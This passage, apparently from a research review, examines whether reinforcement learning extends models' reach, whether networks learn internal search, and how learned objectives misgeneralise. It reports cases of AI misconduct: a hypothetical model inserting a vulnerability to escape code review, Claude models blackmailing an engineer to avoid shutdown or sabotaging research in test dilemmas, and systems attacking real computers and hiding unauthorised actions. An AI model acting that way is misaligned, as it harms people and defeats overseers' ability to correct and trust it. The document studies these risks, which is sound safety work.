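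Partial credit worked because it distinguished between failures. A program that passes six tests out of ten is wrong, but it may be close to one that passes all ten, and once a few attempts pass every test, the strict reward can reinforce them. The number of attempts also mattered. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so 450 steps came to about 346,000 attempts. A success rate of one in 10,000 would usually produce no successes in 128 tries at a puzzle, but in training it would produce one about every 13 steps. We therefore can't tell from the starting model's score of zero whether its true success rate was zero or just very low.

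Training a model on easier problems before harder ones, known as a curriculum, also worked, but only with the right problems. Sun and colleagues tried two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Puzzles about matching repeated colour patterns prepared the model for HAS, which it then mastered almost completely. Puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not help much. On a harder family, PREPEND, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

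A second experiment measured how far new skills carried over. The same model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving polygons. After training on basic scenes, it passed 50 to 75 per cent of slightly harder ones, 15 to 50 per cent of medium ones and less than 10 per cent of hard ones. It also passed 60 to 70 per cent of scenes that combined features it had met only separately, such as a rotating box that also moves, up from almost none before training. It still passed almost none of the scenes that needed a different idea, such as those with starting positions that make the ball's path repeat exactly. For premise 2, this suggests that what the search finds extends to variations and combinations of familiar problems, but not to problems of a new kind.

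Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, claim "decisive evidence" that it does, from their Ariadne project. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images, to find its way through pictures of mazes. Training used only mazes with paths of up to five steps, and the reward gave partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake. The table shows pass@1024, with an extra column for a guesser who knows the path's length and picks each move at random from up, down, left and right.

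| Steps in the path | Starting model | Trained model | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 6 | 0% | 41% | 22% |
| 7 | 0% | 14% | 6% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The guesser's figures come from the pass@k formula, given that a path of n steps has 4^n possible sequences of moves and only one counts as correct. Five moves allow 1,024 sequences, so a model that never finds the right one in 1,024 tries is doing worse than chance. It must be repeating the same mistakes, perhaps by giving answers of the wrong length. Zero successes therefore do not show that the solution was hard to reach.

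On mazes of six and seven steps, longer than any in training, the trained model was right 20 to 30 times as often per try as the guesser. It also found better routes on real street maps, improving its average score from 1.61 to 1.30 (1.0 is the best possible). The score of a copy trained to imitate correct answers to the same mazes worsened to 1.80. On another set of urban maps, though, reinforcement learning made almost no difference.

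### New solutions hidden by lost ones

A model may learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, through 20 passes over about 7,500 training problems. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts at the start, and most of these gains came early in training. But it stopped being able to solve a larger number, so the total fell.

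Picking out problems with 256 failures and testing them again exaggerates the gains, since the base model would also solve some of them on a second round. Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise, and they also ran an experiment that avoids this selection. During training, the model normally makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably high enough that 256 tries would almost certainly include a success, so further training on that problem cannot extend what the model can solve. It can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries, on that problem and on others, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they checked. These updates contained no correct solutions and only made the observed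 mistakes less likely, which left more probability for everything else.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method that gives most of the weight to problems with no successes, but the gain was modest. The method's pass@256 was between 0 and 0.4 points above the base model's on three benchmarks. On a fourth, AIME 2025, it was 10 points above, which amounts to three of the 30 problems.

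Why does ordinary training lose rare solutions? Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, analyse a single choice among several options. Their formula for the average push that training gives to an option v simplifies to

push ∝ π(v) × (A(v) − Ā),

where π(v) is the option's current probability, A(v) is its advantage and Ā is the average advantage over all options. An option with a probability of one in a thousand gets only 1/500 of the push that an equally good option with a probability of one half gets. Early training therefore favours good solutions that are already common. Once a common solution is nearly certain, its advantage is almost the same as the average, so its push fades, and a rarer but better option can start to gain. Yao and colleagues conclude that training first narrows a model's reach and can later widen it.

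The other experiments give little support to the second half of that prediction. In the run that Chen and colleagues followed, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks by 0.4 points but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's reach on two benchmarks grew partway through training but ended below where it began. The choice of training problems probably matters more than the length of training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can extend a model's reach but cause it to forget easy ones. Gains are easier to see on unfamiliar tasks because the model has less to forget.

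Worked solutions from a teacher model can also supply the missing successes. At the start of each of three rounds of training, Cai and colleagues gave five models between 20 and 43 of these solutions, written for problems near the limit of each model's ability. Across the five, the models became able to solve 226 of the 538 problems they had failed to solve in 256 tries, and lost the ability to solve only about 38 others. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, the worked solutions are new demonstrations, so this does not show what search can do without them.

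From this evidence, I think reinforcement learning can take a model to solutions it would almost never have sampled, but usually only with partial credit, carefully chosen problems or a teacher. Standard training tends to lose more rare solutions than it gains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that how far reinforcement learning can take a model depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Nearly all these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

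Losing rare solutions also makes added search less useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated sampling helps most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. A model that has become more reliable on its own may therefore gain less from a search that engineers build around it.

### Move 37

Yue and colleagues contrast language models with Go programs, which had discovered new strategies through reinforcement learning. The best-known example is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves before it improved by playing against itself, and it estimated the chance of a human choosing this move at about one in 10,000.

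AlphaGo's move 37 had a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under a model of human play, which puts that single move 9.2 nats from human play. By the standard of pass@k, it was still within an imitator's reach, since a program that copied human players would have had a 63 per cent chance of choosing it at least once in 10,000 tries. A Go board has only 361 points, so finding the move was easy compared with recognising that it was good, which AlphaGo could do because it had tree search and a value network. In this sense move 37 was also a case of reweighting, so it is little reassurance that a system only reweights what an imitator could produce. A whole game or a long proof can contain dozens of such choices, and their probabilities multiply, so an imitator would be very unlikely to make them all.

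### Mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics offers a different kind of test, because a proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training text. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI used an internal model to solve ten problems on which the main results had not advanced for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each, calculated at an existing model's prices. Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

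In August the AI company Anthropic published a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, found by an unreleased version of its model Claude. According to Anthropic, an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and made thousands of numerical checks. Together, the two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the word fragments that language models write in.

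OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was far larger. Its agents showed that solutions can break down, resolving a famous question. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, this took about 88 hours from when the first agents started and used 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens, more than 4,000 times as many as Claude had used. Checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, took another 17 hours.

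Human knowledge narrowed that search, and a hint about where to look can save a lot of searching. OpenAI began on the problem after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that the rumour led OpenAI to concentrate on a version of the problem that other researchers had often ignored, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

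These results show that systems built on language models can go beyond what they were shown, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the systems also used a great deal of added search. The agents could check ideas and build on earlier work, so their attempts were very different from independent tries. Separating the contributions would require giving a base model the same software and the same number of tokens, and nobody has published such a comparison.

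Mathematics is also where we should expect search to reach furthest, since a checker can score any number of attempts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A strange proof that passes an exact check is valid, but it may still be unreadable. Buckmaster and Alpöge had verified their own AI-generated proof in Lean before OpenAI's agents finished. The accompanying English explanation was barely readable, and they had to work through the proof step by step to put it in a form other mathematicians could follow.

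## Whether neural networks learn to search internally

A Go program searches because its engineers wrote a tree search, and OpenAI's agents searched for a proof because people set many of them to work on the same problem. Premise 1, that some AI systems search, is therefore in doubt only for search that a network learns by itself. The debate over whether networks learn to search was mostly theoretical at first, but since 2024 researchers have examined several trained networks closely enough to test it.

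### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to prefer simple solutions, and that a search procedure is a compressed form of all the answers it can produce. In their example, a few lines of maze-solving code replace a very long list of turns.

One explanation for the preference is that a search may need fewer parameters to be set precisely than equally good heuristics do. Suppose a network can implement a search by getting 1,000 yes-or-no settings right, with the rest free to vary, while the heuristics need 10,000 particular settings. Random settings would then produce the search 2^9000 times as often as the heuristics. Gradient descent does not choose settings at random, but it starts from random ones, so it may be more likely to find a solution that more combinations of settings produce. Similar reasoning is a common explanation of why very large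 networks generalise even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training data.

A second argument is that a search that accepts any goal can also solve its own subproblems. To get from a depot to a farm across a river, a route planner can look for routes from the depot to each bridge, then from each bridge to the farm. One procedure can find all these routes if it takes the start and end points as inputs. A procedure with the farm built in as its destination could not find routes to the bridges. Some shortcuts that speed up a search also work for different goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, suggests where to look first wherever the exit is. Training on varied problems might therefore favour a search that takes its goal as an input. This would have both benefits and risks for safety, since such a search would be as competent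 at pursuing a wrong goal as a right one.

The main reply is that gradient descent does not reward short programs enough. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. If only brevity mattered, a good way to sort a list would be to shuffle it until it happened to be in order. Gradient descent works with a fixed number of layers and multiplications per layer, and a fixed amount of memory, and nothing rewards it for leaving any of this unused. Search takes up capacity that could go to better heuristics. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead means considering up to 27,000 positions, far too many for a network with a few dozen layers to visit one after another.

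The argument from counting parameters also fails for some networks. If a network only multiplies its input by a matrix, every setting of the parameters gives a different behaviour, so no behaviour takes up more of parameter space than any other and simple behaviours have no advantage.

This reply is strongest against a search that evaluates many candidates. A search that rules out most options at once needs less computation, and a network could also learn heuristics that narrow a search to a few promising candidates. A network that can run its layers repeatedly before answering also has more computation available for search.

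### Search in small transformers

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a bare search problem. Each example listed one-way links between points and named a start and a goal, and the network had to give the next point on a path to the goal. An example's difficulty was its lookahead, the number of steps a solver must look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

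A six-layer network trained on randomly drawn graphs did badly once the lookahead reached about five, even though its training data included such cases. Most random graphs need a lookahead of only one or two, and simple shortcuts solve them. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs on which shortcuts failed and every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. The same kind of network, trained on these graphs, solved almost every new example. Training produced a search when no shortcut worked, which both sides of the theoretical dispute could have predicted.

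Saparov and colleagues also worked out the network's method by altering its internal connections and tracing the effects. For every point in the graph, the network stores a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that point 5 is reachable from point 1. The distance covered can double at every layer, so six layers are enough in principle for 64 steps. This weakens the compute objection, because a search that would need many steps in sequence can fit into a few layers if it runs in parallel. But the network needs room to store a set for every point, which it could not do for every position in chess.

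The method did not scale well. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. As the graphs got bigger, fewer training runs found the solution, until almost none did, and making the network larger did not help. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn to search robustly with standard training. But their networks were tiny, and they accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

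### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues designed a network for such games, called DRC, and trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good results but does not supply a model of how the game responds to each move. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. It behaved as if it planned. For instance, it solved 4.7 per cent more levels when it had six extra steps to process the opening position before moving.

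Behaviour like this could also come from complicated heuristics, so Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the network's internal values in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained probes, simple classifiers that read these values, to predict for each square which way the agent would next push a box from it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and editing them changed what the agent did.

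*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how the network builds these routes. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the level. The paper classes 59 of these as path channels, which hold the plan. A high number for a square in a "right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two.

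The network starts a route by activating path channels next to the boxes and targets. It then extends the route one square at a time from both ends, turning only where it has to. Walls put negative numbers into the channels. When a route hits a wall, the same weights that extended the route carry the negative number back along it. This prunes the dead end back to the last junction, where another branch can start. If two routes leave the same box, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. Channels for different directions suppress one another, so the route with slightly stronger activation soon eliminates the other.

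Taufeeque and colleagues tested these mechanisms by interfering with them. When they cut the connections between competing channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They also erased what various channels had stored from earlier steps and measured how many fewer levels the network solved.

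| Channels erased | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row rules out the explanation that the path channels matter more only because there are more of them.

The researchers got the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, to solve a 40×40 level, but they had to make two changes. The part that turns the plan into a move accepts only 10×10 boards, so they replaced it with a small probe. The plan also faded after 10 to 15 squares because the learned weights were only strong enough for short routes, so they scaled up the weights that maintain the plan. The main text gives 1.4 as the scaling factor that worked, but the appendix gives 1.2 and reports that the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4. For premise 2, this means the procedure carries over to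 much larger problems, but the strength of its weights limits how far it can plan without such changes.

### From "no search" to mesa-optimizer

An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), had instead reported, with low confidence, that the same network did not search. It defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. The paper did find strong evidence of a plan, since a probe could predict more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead.

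They had three reasons. They saw the network drop one plan for another, but never found two plans present at the same time. They found no internal value representing how good a plan was. The levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A* had to examine more positions.

The 2025 paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and offers it as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. The main change was in the evidence. By reading individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could see two competing routes active at once and identify the connections that selected between them. They also found that the number representing a step in a route works partly like a value, because it also determines whether that route is selected.

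This value differs from the reward that the network trained on. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the activations do not measure a route's length. The network usually picks short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. To test whether length itself mattered, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. In training, the shortest route was almost always the first to connect, just as "fewest minutes" and "fewest minutes on streets open to cars" almost always picked the same route in the delivery driver's home town. The difference is harmless here, as the researchers say, but it shows how learned search can end up with a proxy that nobody chose.

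Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer also depends on how strictly one reads the definition. It generates candidates, compares them and selects one, using a procedure that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective, and activations that favour whichever route connects first are a weak example of one. The setting also favours search, because hasty moves in Sokoban can make a puzzle unsolvable, and the network's repeated layers and grid-shaped memory suit tracing routes. Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, developed similar mechanisms, but this does not show how often other designs would.

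Pacing is the behaviour most relevant to the compute objection. At the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When they made the network wait six steps before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network can do only a fixed amount of computation per move, and it had learned to get more by making extra moves.

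### Look-ahead in chess, and habits that override it

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether a chess network looks ahead internally or only has very good heuristics. It examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with tree search switched off, using 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because heuristics are least likely to be enough for those puzzles.

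Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues took the values for one square from a slightly altered position, put them into the network's calculation for the original position, and measured how far its confidence in the right move fell. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than they would have expected from heuristics alone. Replacing its values in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the network's confidence from 50 to 13 per cent. Leaving out the square that had changed and the one where the first move lands, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

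They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first, where it is used to choose a move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the strength of this connection, a single number, to zero was at least as damaging as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe that read the network's internal values identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

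Jenner and colleagues studied the best line of play in each puzzle, so their results do not show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network does consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. Leela should also be used with caution as evidence for premise 1 because, although nobody programmed look-ahead into its policy network, the network learned by imitating a tree search, which the Sokoban network did not.

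Look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network had the winning move at a middle or late layer, but its final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 for closer study. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3 per cent. Look-ahead still seemed to be working, since Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects.

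Layer by layer, the network shifted from favouring attack towards favouring safety. To test whether this shift explained the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues calculated a change to the network's internal values that would make it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change applied near the end of the network, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

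That is good evidence that a habit of safe play contributes to the failures, but it may overstate how often the network had found the answer and then discarded it. The same change also let the network solve 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. In those cases there was no visible solution to uncover. Chess puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a network that simply became more aggressive would do better on them.

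When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move, so the training objective did not cause the forgetting. Such positions probably never came up in training, and the network carried over caution that works in ordinary games to puzzles where being cautious loses.

This is a counterexample to premise 3. A sacrifice is a mild version of an extreme policy because it is unusual and has a high payoff. Here, the system's look-ahead found a better move, but learned habits then shifted it back towards ordinary play. A network that searches internally may therefore behave less extremely than its search alone would suggest. But this protection is limited. With enough tree search around the network, Leela still finds the forgotten moves, although it needs more search to do so because the final layer favours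 ordinary moves. The habit also favours whatever was normal in training, which is not always safe.

### Planning inside language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, although it writes one token at a time and could wait until the end of the line to look for a suitable word. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

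When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for other words into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. The intervention worked only at the line break. This looks something like a very small search, since the model has two candidate endings and the one it uses shapes the words before it. However, the results do not show that the model works out where each ending would lead and compares the outcomes.

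It is also unclear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method relies on a more readable replacement for part of the model, which reproduces the original imperfectly, so they may have missed some planning. They also describe their published cases as a biased sample.

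Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter test. They count a model as planning only if an internal feature represents a word that the model will write later, and suppressing that feature early changes the next word, changes the words in between and makes the later word disappear. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. It completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed the test. The model combined information about sound and meaning only when it came to write the last word.

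On programming problems, the same model planned in some places and improvised in others, even within a single program. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature for the index "1", which selects that element, was active several tokens before the model wrote the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its tests. The model planned both with and without instruction tuning, but more successfully with it, so the tuning seems to have refined an existing ability.

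Larger language models probably plan more. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, models had to write "an" rather than "a" before a word such as "accountant". The models that succeeded had a feature for "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and models of 4 and 8 billion parameters had the beginnings of the same mechanism. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

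Many claims about planning rest on weaker evidence than these interventions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning, which a probe can detect, from places in the network where changing the information changes the output. A probe can predict a later word because the context makes that word likely, even if the model doesn't use the prediction. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had picked up channels that correlated with the plan but did not cause it.

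The studies of language models show short plans, sometimes with more than one candidate. None shows a general search that compares long plans against a stable objective inside a single pass through the network. They also cover models far smaller than the best models of 2026, so they provide little evidence about what the larger models contain.

### What written reasoning adds

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. It can then read that token back and continue from there, so a model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. It can also use the tokens to record the options it has tried. Writing tokens helps a language model in roughly the way that pacing helps the Sokoban agent, and this considerably weakens the compute objection.

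In theory, a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can carry out any computation, but training may not find the right procedure. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to write out a search of a graph, following a path until it ran out and then backing up to the last point with an untried branch. Three layers were enough for every size of graph they tested, because each step needed only a little computation. But training became harder as the graphs grew, and larger models used more computation to learn the task than small ones.

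Their pessimism about transformers has not held up well for the systems people now use, which combine written reasoning with reinforcement learning and often with tools for checking ideas. Claude's 650 attempted ideas on the Riemann hypothesis were a search in the ordinary sense, even though all of them failed. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1 learned to notice and correct mistakes in its written reasoning. So for language models, premise 1 has better support from what they write than from what researchers have found inside them.

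A written search is also easier to inspect, since people can read which options a model tried and its stated reasons for rejecting them. But that record may not match the computation behind it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one path estimates the size of the answer while another computes its last digit. But when they asked the model how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

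## Why extreme policies may be harmful

A search can stay competent on unfamiliar problems and return very unusual policies without hurting anyone, as the searches for mathematical proofs did. Whether it does harm depends on whether its objective is reliable only near the training data (premise 4) and whether many high-scoring extreme policies are harmful (premise 5).

### What training leaves open

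Training scores a system only in the situations it visits, so all objectives that would be best served by the same behaviour in those situations fit the training data equally well. In the mazes where every door was red, for example, "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit equally well. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls the set of objectives that fit the training data the "training-compatible goal set". A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent's action is the one with the highest expected reward.

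The set of objectives that fit the training is large because rewards in unvisited states can often vary freely. Suppose an agent could not have reached ten new states during training, and each can be worth either 0 or 1. Every objective that fits then comes in 2^10, or 1,024, versions, which assign the same rewards in training but may differ in any of the new states. More training of the same kind does not shrink the set, because it returns to states where all the versions assign the same rewards.

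A real network has less freedom than this because it responds to features that appear in many states, such as colour, shape or position, rather than storing a separate reward for each state. What it learned about old states therefore affects the rewards it gives new ones, and this effect depends heavily on which features it learned.

### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an objective other than the intended one. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun. In this platform game, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels,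 all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agents hit the coin slightly more often than that, so it may have had a small influence on them.

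When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the failure became much less common, and more randomness helped further. This is encouraging for designers who know which feature to vary. But the original 100,000 levels were also varied, and that variety taught the agents to handle obstacles without teaching them to seek the coin.

To find out what the agent had learned to pursue, Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment in which it could pass through the wall at the end of the level. If its objective had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but it kept moving right in all 114 trials. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave the highest value to being beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different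 proxies for reaching the coin.

Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. It is hard to say which choice would be right, because nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.

The agents in these experiments were plain feedforward networks, and Langosco and colleagues note that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The agents' failure, like that of Barnett's lunar lander, did not have to involve search. It was also harmless, since the agents only ran past a coin. Search is dangerous because it lets a system do much more in pursuit of the wrong objective.

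### Better planning for the wrong goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains this with an agent that plans using two learned models. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), estimates the reward for each predicted state. The agent predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

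If this agent fails in a new situation because its transition model is wrong, improving that model should help. But if the reward model is biased, a better transition model lets the agent plan more competently for the wrong goal, which may make the result worse. For example, if a delivery planner's reward model doesn't penalise driving down pedestrian streets, adding missing pedestrian streets to its map lets it drive down those too.

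In an October 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gave the example of a model that is rewarded when people deploy the code it writes. People sometimes miss subtle faults in that code. Training gives the model the objective of getting code deployed, which is close to what people want as long as they check everything. Later, they trust the model enough to let it run experiments without reviewing every change. The best plan for its objective is then to insert a vulnerability into the company's code so that it can deploy as much as it likes without oversight.

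Dragan thought the models of 2024 could not carry out such a plan, because they could not optimise their goals well in new situations. She expected this kind of misalignment to pose large risks once models could pursue goals coherently despite changes in the time horizon, the rules of the environment or the available information. A wrong objective therefore becomes dangerous largely because the model is competent in new situations (premise 2).

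### Do values carry over as far as competence?

In a 2022 post on what he called the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares gave a reason to expect competence to carry over further than values. He argued that failed plans correct a capable system's false beliefs wherever it goes. Nothing corrects a wrong goal in the same way. The CoinRun agent would have quickly found out if it had misjudged a jump, but running past the coin did not set back the objective it had learned.

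Beren Millidge defended the opposite view in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about. People can judge many outcomes they don't know how to achieve, and developers can often train a reward model more easily than a policy that scores well on it. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text before anyone trains them to behave well. Finally, a system that is unsure whether an unfamiliar outcome is good can treat it as bad, but caution alone cannot make it competent at an unfamiliar task.

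These arguments show that a model can predict what people value in new situations, but premise 4 is about what its search optimises for. Dragan, who makes the same distinction, worried ten years ago that a cleaning robot might not predict that people would want it to spare a house of cards. Today's models can predict this, but developers have no reliable way to extract that information and make it the target. When Dragan asked a model whether to make people only think they were happy, its answer changed between no and yes depending on whether she asked for an explanation. Judging also stops being easy when a search looks for the judge's mistakes, as the experiments with proxy reward models showed.

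*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence that values can carry over. Earlier Claude models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various kinds of data and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

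| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row shows that a model may learn little from examples of correct behaviour alone. In every example, an assistant declined to do the harmful thing in a situation very like the test, yet the measured rate fell by only a third. Training on test-like dilemmas could greatly reduce the measured rate, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

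The last row is more encouraging. In those conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the examples were quite unlike the test, in which the model acts by itself. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmlessness.

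Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less positive. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods are evidently not enough.

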